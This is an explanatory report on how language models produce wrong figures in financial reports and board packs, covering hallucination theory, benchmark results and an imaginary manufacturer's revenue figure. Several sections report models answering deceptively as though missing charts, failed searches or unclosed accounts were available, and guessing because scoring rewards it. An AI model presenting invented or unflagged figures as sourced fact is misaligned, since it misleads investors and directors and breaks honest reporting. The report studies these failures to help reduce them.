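# AI Errors in Financial Reports and Board Materials: Causes, Checks and Consequences

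## How companies produce their figures and where AI comes in

A company's financial figures start as records of single transactions and end up in documents that managers, directors and investors read. Accountants add up the records, correct them, convert currencies and write explanations of the results. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, finance staff have given some of the writing and calculation to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text on request. These models write fluently about money, but they sometimes give figures that no ledger contains, misread tables or get percentages wrong, and the sentences with errors look like the correct ones around them. The harm depends largely on how far an error spreads before somebody notices it. A wrong growth rate in an internal slide may lead a manager to a poor decision,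 while the same number in an earnings release reaches people who buy and sell shares based on it.

### One revenue figure, from ledger to filing

An imaginary American manufacturer with one subsidiary in Germany is preparing its revenue figure for the third quarter. The figure begins in the general ledger, the master record of a company's transactions. When the American business ships an order, its billing system posts an entry there. After the quarter ends, the accountants check that each sale is recorded in the right period. The controller, who runs the accounting department, approves revenue of $268.4 million for the American business, and a counterpart in Germany approves €96.0 million for the subsidiary.

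Group accountants then consolidate the two sets of books, which means combining them as if they belonged to one company. They translate the euros at the quarter's average exchange rate, say $1.10, and get $105.6 million, for a total of $374.0 million. They then subtract the $11.6 million that came from parts the German company sold to its American parent, because sales within a group don't count as its revenue. This leaves $362.4 million. The consolidated accounts are then the source of record for group revenue, meaning the system or document that the company treats as authoritative for a figure.

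The planning and analysis team puts the $362.4 million into the management accounts, the regular report that executives use to run the business. The team compares it with the budget and with last year's third-quarter figure of $345.1 million, calculates growth of 5.0%, and writes a few paragraphs explaining the differences. The calculations are simple, but the ledger does not contain their results, so somebody has to work them out, usually in a spreadsheet.

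The chief financial officer's staff shorten all this for the board pack, the set of papers that directors receive before a meeting. The company secretary collects and sends out the papers, and the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting, reads the numbers most closely. Meanwhile, the investor relations team, which deals with shareholders and analysts, drafts the earnings release with finance and the lawyers. By now the figure may have become "revenue of $362 million, up 5%". The investor relations team usually also drafts the script that the chief executive and chief financial officer read on the earnings call.

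Finally, the company files Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that American public companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The outside auditor reviews the interim statements, which takes less work than the annual audit, and the chief executive and finance chief each certify the filing. The reporting team also tags the figures in XBRL, the machine-readable format for company filings. It tags $362.4 million as revenue, in US dollars, for the three months to September 30, so that investors' software can read the figure automatically. The release, the call and the filing are all public disclosure, meaning information a company gives investors.

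On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the new Form 10-S would require much the same disclosures as the quarterly Form 10-Q, but for the longer period. The annual Form 10-K would stay. The plan was still a proposal in late November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

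The same number now appears in half a dozen documents, sometimes as 362.4, sometimes as 362 and sometimes only as "5%". Accountants trace each appearance back to the source of record and confirm that the value, unit, period and label agree. This check, called the tie-out, long predates AI.

### Where language models enter

The most detailed account of who uses AI in reporting, and for what, comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator of auditors and company reporting. It commissioned Lancaster University to survey and interview people who prepare reports. Companies still use older software for much of the early work. The FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026) found that 68% of the 50 preparers who answered a question about machine learning, scripted automation and similar tools used them to extract financial data.

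Preparers use generative AI mostly for writing and editing text. Of 70 preparers using or piloting it, 61% had it draft narrative sections and 57% had it copyedit. Fewer used it for combining data sources (39%), generating visuals (36%), digital tagging (24%) and the calculations behind disclosures (23%). The gap may narrow, since 43% said they planned to use it for tagging and 40% for calculations. These percentages combine financial statements, sustainability reporting and narrative, so we can't tell from the 61% how often a model drafts the paragraph about revenue.

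People interviewed for the FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* said they used AI for modest drafting tasks, such as describing a chart or rolling last year's text forward, and wrote the opinion and explanation themselves. Senior staff reported AI drafting much less often than junior staff did. The FRC suspects this is because senior staff see less of the first drafts. If so, some executives are approving text without knowing that a model wrote the first version.

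Investor relations teams also use AI. Gartner's *AI Implementation Guide* (2026), which the research and advisory firm offers its clients, covers using AI to build earnings presentations, develop scripts and prepare for investor meetings.

Vendors sell tools that write the first draft of the board pack. *The definitive guide to AI for the board pack* (Pantelides) describes a program sold by Board Intelligence that turns rough notes and management reports into a performance update for directors. The guide still requires the writer to check every fact. *When risk gets lost in the noise* (Shackell and Williams, 2026), from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, which also sells governance consulting, describes management teams using AI to draft summaries and extract risks from supporting papers, and directors using it on the finished pack to pull out themes and compare versions. A revenue figure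 can therefore pass through a language model twice, first when management writes the summary and again when a director condenses it, but only management's version goes through the company's own checks.

### How many companies do this

The available numbers come from surveys, mostly run by firms that sell software or advice to the kinds of people they question, and the results vary a good deal depending on what they ask.

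KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026) puts active AI use in finance functions at 75%, up from 30% in 2024. KPMG, which sells audits, assurance and AI advice, surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in March 2026. Of these, 58% worked in technology or financial services, which KPMG acknowledges affects the headline figure. Gartner's figures rose much less, from 37% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 59% in mid-2025, when Gartner (2025) surveyed 183 finance leaders. The firms' 2024 figures differ by 28 points, though they seem to answer the same question. KPMG also changed the scope of its question between surveys, so its claim that use "more than doubled" indicates little beyond the direction of change. Both firms count any kind of AI, not only language models.

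Companies that use the tools may also have had trouble introducing them. In a March 2026 survey of 204 finance leaders by Gartner (2026), 63% said implementation had been slower than expected in 2025, and forecasting and insight generation were among the lowest-rated uses.

The most relevant figures again come from the regulator, the FRC. It found that 39% of the British preparers it surveyed between February and April 2026 were already using generative AI in corporate reporting, and another 31% were piloting it. The sample was small, at 103 people, but the FRC doesn't sell reporting software, so it has no commercial reason to overstate adoption.

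Irwin's *The State of Investor Relations in 2026*, based on 223 respondents, reports that 42% of investor relations teams use AI, up from 6% a year earlier. The main uses are drafting and research. Irwin sells software to these teams and belongs to the data company FactSet, as ProFundCom's *IR Teams’ AI Use Jumps From 6% to 42% in a Year* notes. The rise is so steep that a change in who answered the survey may explain part of it.

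Directors report the heaviest use of all. OnBoard, which sells board software, found in its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months. Of those, 54% use it to summarise board books or other documents, or about half of all the directors surveyed. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports lower figures from a poll of 104 directors of American public companies, which a rival vendor, Diligent, helped conduct. In that poll, 82% had used generative AI and roughly 30% had summarised board materials with it. The non-profit boards in OnBoard's sample can't explain the gap, because 62% of the AI users among its commercial directors summarise documents with it, a higher share than among the rest.

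*AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026) reports that three in four of the 777 Norwegian board members surveyed used AI in board work, slightly below both vendors' figures. Financial analysis was a far less common use than summarising and note-taking. A university led the survey, working with KPMG and the board-software company Orgbrain.

Company secretaries and in-house lawyers give a different picture. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body, surveyed mainly these groups, and 71% of respondents at public companies did not know whether their directors used AI for meetings. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) also reports that 47% of public companies do not expressly support such use. Both pictures can be true, because directors can paste a board paper into a chatbot at home, where the sender cannot see them do it.

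### How a language model writes a number

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a number such as 362.4 may take several. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far. Software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. Training sets the billions of internal values that determine these probabilities. Developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and adjust the values when its predictions are wrong. They then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

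No step in that loop looks up a figure in a ledger. Pantelides quotes an investor who says generative AI deals in "more and less likely" rather than right and wrong. If the text includes the consolidated accounts, "362.4" will normally be by far the most likely way to finish a sentence about the quarter's revenue. If the accounts are missing, some other number will be the most likely, because of how developers train and test these models.

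A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, including the instructions, any attached documents, the conversation and its own answer. Beyond what it learned in training, the model can draw only on what is in this window. A whole board pack fits easily in the windows of current models, but a large company's ledger, with millions of entries, does not, so a person or software has to choose which entries to include.

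Retrieval is the usual way to choose what the model reads. Software splits the company's documents into passages, searches for those that best match the question, and places them in the context window before the model answers. This works well for prose. For figures in a database, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues at EY, an accounting and consulting firm, recommend giving the model a description of the database's structure and some sample queries, because searching by similarity of meaning generally doesn't suit tables (*Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*).

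With tool use, the model writes a request, such as a database query or a few lines of code, instead of writing the answer directly. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the context window. A calculator tool can do the division for revenue growth exactly, but the model still has to pick the right two numbers to divide. Retrieval has a similar weakness. If a search returns last year's accounts instead of this year's, the model may copy a genuine figure from the wrong year.

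### Three ways for a figure to be wrong

Suppose the manufacturer's planning team gives a model the consolidated accounts and asks for a paragraph on the quarter. The model writes that growth came from "an 8% rise in Asia-Pacific sales", but nothing the team supplied, including the accounts, has a line for Asia-Pacific. The 8% is an invented figure, which means a number with no counterpart in the model's sources.

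A model can also have the right data and calculate the wrong result. For example, if revenue rose from $345.1 million last year to $362.4 million this year, it grew by $17.3 million, or 5.0% of last year's revenue. A model that divides the increase by this year's revenue instead will report growth of 4.8%.

If the German accountants had posted a €2.0 million invoice twice, the consolidated accounts would show $364.6 million, and the model would copy that figure accurately. The figure would also pass a tie-out, since it agrees with the source of record. Only someone checking the ledger itself would find the mistake. Companies seem to know they are exposed to this risk. *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), a survey report by the reporting-software company Workiva, found that only 11% of executives thought their data good enough for AI. Workiva sells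 a remedy for that problem, but the FRC's interviewees also raised concerns about fragmented and inconsistent data.

People often call all of these errors hallucinations. Strictly, a hallucination is a claim in a model's output that neither its source material nor the real world supports. The Asia-Pacific figure and the 4.8% both fit this definition, and Shoeibi and colleagues likewise count invented numbers and wrong arithmetic as hallucinations. The double-counted revenue is not a hallucination because the source supports it, and a better model would not have prevented the error.

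Not all of these errors matter to investors. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably take it into account, and the size of an error alone does not determine whether it is material.

The 4.8% is only 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) off, which makes the error hard to notice. Reviewers compare a figure with what they expect. Anyone who knew the company would have questioned revenue of $362.4 billion or growth of 50%, but growth of 4.8% fits the budget, the general sense of how the quarter went and the sentence around it. A routine check that flags only large departures from forecast will miss it, and a reader who remembers "about 5%" will put the difference down to rounding. Somebody has to redo the division to catch the error, and people seldom do that when the answer looks fine. A model that generates likely text will tend to produce plausible numbers even when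 they are wrong, so many of its errors fall in the range where reviewers are least suspicious.

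## Why language models invent figures

The manufacturer's planning team gave its model no figure for Asia-Pacific sales, but the model wrote 8% instead of stating that it had none. The best-known explanation for this behaviour comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In the version revised for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to predict text leaves a model with plausible wrong answers for facts it could not have learned, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward it for giving those answers.

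### From judging statements to writing them

The argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test where half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a cutoff (one divided by the number of plausible errors), the model's answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". They then prove a link between the model's mistakes on the test and its mistakes in writing:

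writing error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often such statements really occur. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could predict better by rescaling them.

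The factor of two comes from counting two kinds of mistake. The first is a false statement above the cutoff. The model writes such a statement at least twice as often as the test shows it, because errors fill only half of the test. The second is a true statement below the cutoff. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as they really have, but the few true ones can receive only a little of it, so most of it goes to false ones.

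Suppose somebody asks a model how fast a small private company grew last year, without giving it any documents, and only one of 100 plausible answers is right. A model that can't tell the answers apart gives each a probability of 1%, just below the cutoff of 1/99, so it rejects them all and gets half the test wrong. By the formula, its error rate when writing is then at least about 99%, as expected from a random pick among 100. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so cleaning up the data would not solve the problem.

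### Facts that appear only once

A language model can learn spelling patterns from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated model's hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

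The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear in it at all. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

Some company figures appear in training text far more often than others. Thousands of web pages repeat a large listed company's annual revenue, while one division's third-quarter sales may appear in a single filing. Unpublished figures in management accounts should not appear in the training text at all, so a model can get them only from documents somebody gives it. Financial figures are less arbitrary than birthdays, though. A model can learn that mature manufacturers tend to grow by a few per cent a year, which helps it produce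 plausible but incorrect figures.

### Why guessing pays

Developers could teach models to decline to answer in later training, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the way the field scores its tests works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by declining whenever its guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average.

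Suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. If a model is 60% sure of a growth rate, its expected score for answering is 0.6 points under ordinary scoring, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points, with the 9-point penalty, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, its expected score with that penalty is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points, so it should answer. A company might reasonably set t at 0.99 for a figure in a public filing, which would make the penalty 99 points.

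Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions and got only 20.8% wrong, but it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy because it got 16.0% right. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only right answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, it declined 1.5% of the questions and its errors rose to 76.7%.

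In February 2026 the researchers gave the same questions to four larger models, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and declines if the two answers differ. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the reported scores with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
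|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy score, even though it cut Gemini's wrong answers by two thirds. When the researchers stated the scoring in each question, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty they tested. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question. An analyst who adds "answer only if you are 90% sure" to a prompt should not expect the model to follow it.

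### How far the explanation holds

The evidence for the incentive argument is mostly indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing and that a useful safeguard loses points on them. They did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules, so it is still unclear how much of the problem the scoring causes.

The mathematics relies on a simplified world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 version, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about the probabilities involved, the earlier bound from 2023 becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. It derives new bounds to complement the old one. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the relationship between hallucinations, facts seen once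 and calibration.

Models have often made up the titles of articles they cite, which is harder to explain by the seen-once rule. Authors publicise their work, so a title usually appears in many places, and by that rule models should rarely get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that the rule gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network can also be poor at storing facts that appear many times in its training data. That is a fair answer, but it means the share of facts seen once can't predict how often a model will be wrong.

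The theory also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. The minimum applies to calibrated models, and further training can make a model decline to answer where a pure text predictor would guess. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point.

### When the number is missing

In office use, a model often lacks the figures it needs because of an ordinary mishap. Suppose an analyst attaches the third-quarter accounts to a chat and asks for a summary, but the upload fails, or the file is a scan from which the software extracts no text. The context window then contains only the request and perhaps a file name. In training text, summaries of quarterly accounts nearly always contain figures, so the model is likely to produce some. The analyst believes the model has read the file, and the summary looks as if it were based on it.

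OpenAI has tested something very similar. It removed all the images from a benchmark of questions about charts and measured how often its models gave a deceptive response, such as answering as though the chart were there. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 87% for o3, its previous leading reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing content and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. The drop is some of the best evidence for the incentive argument, although the test closely resembled the training and the two models differ in other ways.

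Later models did worse. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered without the image about 34% of the time, whether the instructions on format were loose or strict. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did so 54% of the time under loose instructions and 88.8% under strict ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 was following instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to say that the image was missing.

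A slide template puts a model in the same position. The manufacturer's template might have a row for each region and a growth column, with an instruction to fill every cell to one decimal place. The model fills in the Americas and Europe from the accounts, but the accounts have no line for Asia-Pacific. The column heading, the cells above and the instruction all make a percentage the most likely continuation, so the model writes one. Allowing "not available" as an entry at least removes the conflict between following the format and reporting the gap.

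Searches can also fail without anybody noticing. A search for the German subsidiary's third-quarter revenue may return last year's accounts, or a report on the German market that doesn't give the company's revenue. The model then has relevant text that lacks the figure it was asked for, and may invent one.

OpenAI has measured a simpler version of this, in which the search tool returns only errors. The rate of deceptive responses was 61% for o3, 11% for GPT-5 and about 9% for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra to mention that search was unavailable. These results probably understate the risk when a search returns the wrong document, because the model then gets no error message to show that something has failed.

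Sometimes a model is asked for a figure that doesn't exist yet. On October 3 the chief executive asks the assistant for third-quarter revenue, but the accountants won't close the quarter until the middle of the month. The files contain the first two quarters, last year's $345.1 million and the budget, and something like $360 million would fit all of them. The model writes "third-quarter revenue was $360 million" without saying that this is an estimate. If the figure turns out to be close, nobody will have a reason to ask where it came from. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information, OpenAI found that GPT-5 declined to answer only 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

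### Fine-tuning on financial text

Developers can adapt a general model to finance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples from the field. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found that a small model invented more figures after fine-tuning, although one might expect further training on financial writing and arithmetic to reduce such errors.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model from 2023. The first was trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the second on the same kind of material plus 500 financial questions and answers and 2,000 arithmetic exercises. Each version then summarised 240 short texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 taken from real 10-K filings. Half of the texts contained amounts, such as sums of money, and the rest contained none.

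Li and Liu sorted unsupported content into three levels by how hard it is to detect. Overt hallucinations are amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a simple text search can find. Covert-explicit hallucinations are amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", which somebody has to compare with the source. Covert-implicit hallucinations include unsupported percentages and statements such as "revenue increased", and checking them requires understanding the sentence. The table gives the share of summaries flagged at each level.

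| Version of the model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on questions and arithmetic | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The original model's 17.9% is mostly false alarms, where the model had paraphrased the source faithfully. The study's abstract gives the last version's overt rate as 98%, but the detailed results support 90.8%.

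Li and Liu say that strict metrics, which count only overt cases, understate the risk because they miss everything at the other two levels. Strict metrics do undercount unsupported claims, since a summary with one invented dollar amount may also contain an invented trend. But in Li and Liu's results, they don't make the fine-tuned models look reliable, because the overt check flagged far more of those models' summaries than either of the other two checks did.

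The overt check could also overstate how often the models invented figures. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts, and Li and Liu attribute these flags to figures the model had copied correctly. The same fault may have inflated the fine-tuned models' rates on those texts. The 120 texts without amounts give a cleaner comparison, because any sum of money in their summaries must be invented. The original model added one in 0.8% of cases, the version trained on financial writing in 96.7% and the version with arithmetic training in 90.0%.

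The fine-tuned models had memorised stock phrases and inserted them whatever the source was about. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries from the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the other model's summaries. When one source reported growth of 142%, the models gave figures of 11% to 14% instead.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. Training on arithmetic alone raised the share of answers within 1% of the correct one from zero to 32% in a separate test of 50 calculations. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain it either. Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its overt rate was 64.6%, although it avoided inventing some figures only because it got stuck repeating sentences. The arithmetic exercises always called for a number and never showed the model when to leave one out, which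 fits Kalai and colleagues' point about rewarding answers.

These rates come from one small, old model and a few thousand training examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often a current commercial model would invent a figure. They are still a reason for a company to test a fine-tuned model on documents with the figures removed before relying on the model's summaries.

### How often current models guess

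The most recent comparison of leading models is in *All evaluations*, a set of rankings by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of factual questions from several fields, which models may decline to answer. The main score ranges from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining carries no penalty. In the latest ranking, from late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6 Astra led an earlier ranking with 44.

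Claude Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. So even the most accurate model gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of those missed questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In a ranking from earlier in 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%. In a later ranking, Artificial Analysis found a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Even a model that knows little can achieve a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, so a buyer needs to look at accuracy as well.

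These questions test what a model remembers, and error rates are much lower when it can look things up. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 with web browsing on, using finance and tax prompts that resembled those of real users. But the same model answered more than half of the questions about charts it had never received. To learn how a model behaves when a file fails to load, a company has to test it with the file missing.

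## Misread, miscalculated and inconsistent figures

A model can also get a figure wrong even when the correct data is in its context window. This extract is from the accounts of another imaginary company.

| In thousands of dollars | This year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | 412,600 | 386,100 |
| Operating income, third quarter | 50,700 | 45,600 |
| Revenue, first nine months | 1,198,400 | |

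Third-quarter revenue rose by 26,500, or 6.9%, from 386,100 last year to 412,600. The operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, was 50,700 ÷ 412,600, or 12.29%, compared with 45,600 ÷ 386,100, or 11.81%, a year earlier. A correct summary would say that revenue rose 6.9% to $412.6 million and that the margin widened from 11.8% to 12.3%, by about 48 basis points. Subtracting the rounded margins gives 50 basis points instead.

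### Wrong scale, period or company

The words "in thousands of dollars" appear only once, and the model has to apply them to every number below. If it doesn't, revenue of $412.6 million becomes $412,600. If it assumes the table is in millions, as many companies' accounts are, revenue becomes $412.6 billion. A reader would notice either mistake in the revenue line, but might miss it deep in a note on leases.

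How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. It hid one number at a time in management's discussion of the results and asked each model to restore the number from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The main test had 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 37.0%. It would have scored 57.7% if it had got every scale right, so scale mistakes explain about a third of its errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 97.8% of the values correctly, including their scale, and lost more marks on units such as the currency.

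The table also makes it easy to pick the wrong period. A model might give $1,198.4 million, the nine-month figure, as third-quarter revenue. It might divide the quarter's operating income by nine-month revenue and get a margin of 4.2%. If it swaps the two columns, it will report that revenue fell by 6.4%.

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model how a company's revenue from one region had changed. The model gave the correct shares, 70% and 65%, but assigned them to the wrong years, so it reported a fall as a rise.

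Fin-RATE has 7,500 questions about the SEC filings of 43 companies from 2020 to 2025. A third concern a single passage, a third follow one company over several years, and a third compare companies. In the main test, 17 models received the passages they needed. Three language models judged the answers, and some of these judges were also among the models tested. GPT-5 with web search did best on the questions that span years or companies. The table compares its results with those of human experts.

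| Questions about | GPT-5, fully correct | GPT-5, correct but incomplete | GPT-5, wrong | Experts, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single passage | 43.0% | 41.4% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| One company over several years | 43.5% | 31.6% | 23.7% | 1.6% |
| Several companies | 43.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% | 2.5% |

GPT-5's factual errors nearly doubled from questions about single passages to questions comparing companies, though its share of fully correct answers hardly changed across the three kinds of question. Wrong answers had replaced incomplete ones. That is worse for a company drafting a report, because an editor can often see that an answer is incomplete, but a wrong answer may look finished.

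Across all the models, Jiang and colleagues attributed 5.0% of the errors on multi-year questions to mixed-up periods, 8.4% to invented trends and 35.4% to misunderstanding the question. Models often summarised each year separately when the question asked how something had changed.

How a company's software searches its documents also affects this risk. On the multi-year questions, a keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a search by similarity of meaning. A keyword search can match "2024" exactly, whereas a search by meaning can confuse this year's paragraph on revenue with last year's because they mean almost the same thing.

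A model can also attach a correct number to the wrong business. It might write that "the European division's revenue was $412.6 million" when that is the revenue of the whole group. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a model comparing two companies, Houston and Cadiz, attributed Houston's improving liquidity and the reasons for it to Cadiz. Cadiz's cash position had got worse.

Models fine-tuned for finance were especially poor at these comparisons. One of them, Fin-R1, had the best score of any model on single passages, at 57.5%, but got only 3.3% of the questions about several companies fully right. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training on single documents leads such models to fill gaps with familiar financial patterns. Li and Liu's small fine-tuned models similarly inserted the same memorised amounts into unrelated summaries.

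### Figures that should not be compared

The company's margin rose by 0.5 percentage points. If a model writes that it "rose 0.5%", that literally means a rise from 11.8% to just under 11.9%. The relative change, calculated from the unrounded margins, is 4.0%. If a model calculates this correctly but calls it "4.0 percentage points", it implies a margin of 15.8%. All of these numbers are believable for a manufacturer. People also get margins wrong, as the ride-hailing company Lyft did when it announced a margin gain ten times too large.

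A model can also make a wrong comparison by using figures that the company has since restated. Suppose the company originally reported revenue of $391.4 million for last year's third quarter, then found that it had failed to deduct $5.3 million of customer discounts. It corrected revenue to the $386.1 million in the table, and operating income fell by the same amount, from $50.9 million to $45.6 million. A model that takes its comparison from last year's filing, which still contains the old figures, will write that revenue rose 5.4%, that operating income slipped slightly and that the margin shrank from 13.0% to 12.3%. Each number can be traced to a genuine company document, but the margin actually rose, from a corrected 11.8%.

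Many companies also publish adjusted measures, which exclude costs that management considers unusual, alongside the statutory measures defined by accounting rules. If this year's operating income is $50.7 million after $6.2 million of restructuring costs, adjusted operating income is $56.9 million and the adjusted margin is 13.8%. A model that compares this margin with last year's statutory margin of 11.8% will report an improvement of about 198 basis points, four times the real one. Both inputs would pass a tie-out if the person checking looked only at the values and not the labels.

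FAITH doesn't show how often models make these two mistakes. Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if three leading models agreed that it could be worked out from the material supplied. They acknowledge that this may have removed the most ambiguous cases. Sentences that could refer to either an original or a restated figure were probably among them.

### Calculations with several steps

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the hidden numbers by the work needed to restore them. In the imaginary company's table, the revenue of 412,600 can be looked up directly. Calculating the 6.9% growth means comparing one measure at two dates, and calculating the 12.3% margin means combining two measures. Numbers in the hardest group require three or more measures or a chain of calculations. The 48 basis points, for example, take two divisions and a subtraction.

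| Model | Direct lookup | One measure, compared | Two measures | Several measures or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 1 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity matters more than anything else, but their evidence for the hardest group is limited to ten numbers. In a smaller set labelled by financial experts, that group had eight numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got six right, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 got three each. On the easier groups, Gemini was slightly better at calculating numbers than at copying them. These three models also chose the numbers for the main test, which may have favoured them.

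In one hard calculation, models had to work out what a property fund paid for its 90% stake in a venture that bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the centre's price and wrongly answered $55.9 million. They overlooked the mortgage, which appeared in a table only as an 18.1% owner's $7.2 million share.

Gemini 2.5 Pro divided $7.2 million by 18.1% to estimate the whole mortgage at $39.7 million, subtracted that from the price, and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million. This gave the correct answer, $20.2 million, though rounding helped slightly, since the unrounded result is $20.1 million. The other two models multiplied correctly, so a calculator would not have prevented their errors.

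In large spreadsheets, models must also work out which cells belong together. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on about 500 questions each, using 24 spreadsheets of fictional investments with layouts taken from eight real private equity files. The software converted each spreadsheet to plain text, which removed the merged cells, bold subtotals and coloured sections that help people navigate. The models had to answer without running code.

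Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, answering 82.4% of questions correctly. The three best models together answered 93.6% of simple lookups correctly, but only 76.2% of questions about totals, averages and maximums. Their accuracy was 66.7% when counting companies or investments in each fund, which requires knowing where one fund ends and the next begins. When asked for the median ratio of net debt to earnings across all funds, they were right a third of the time.

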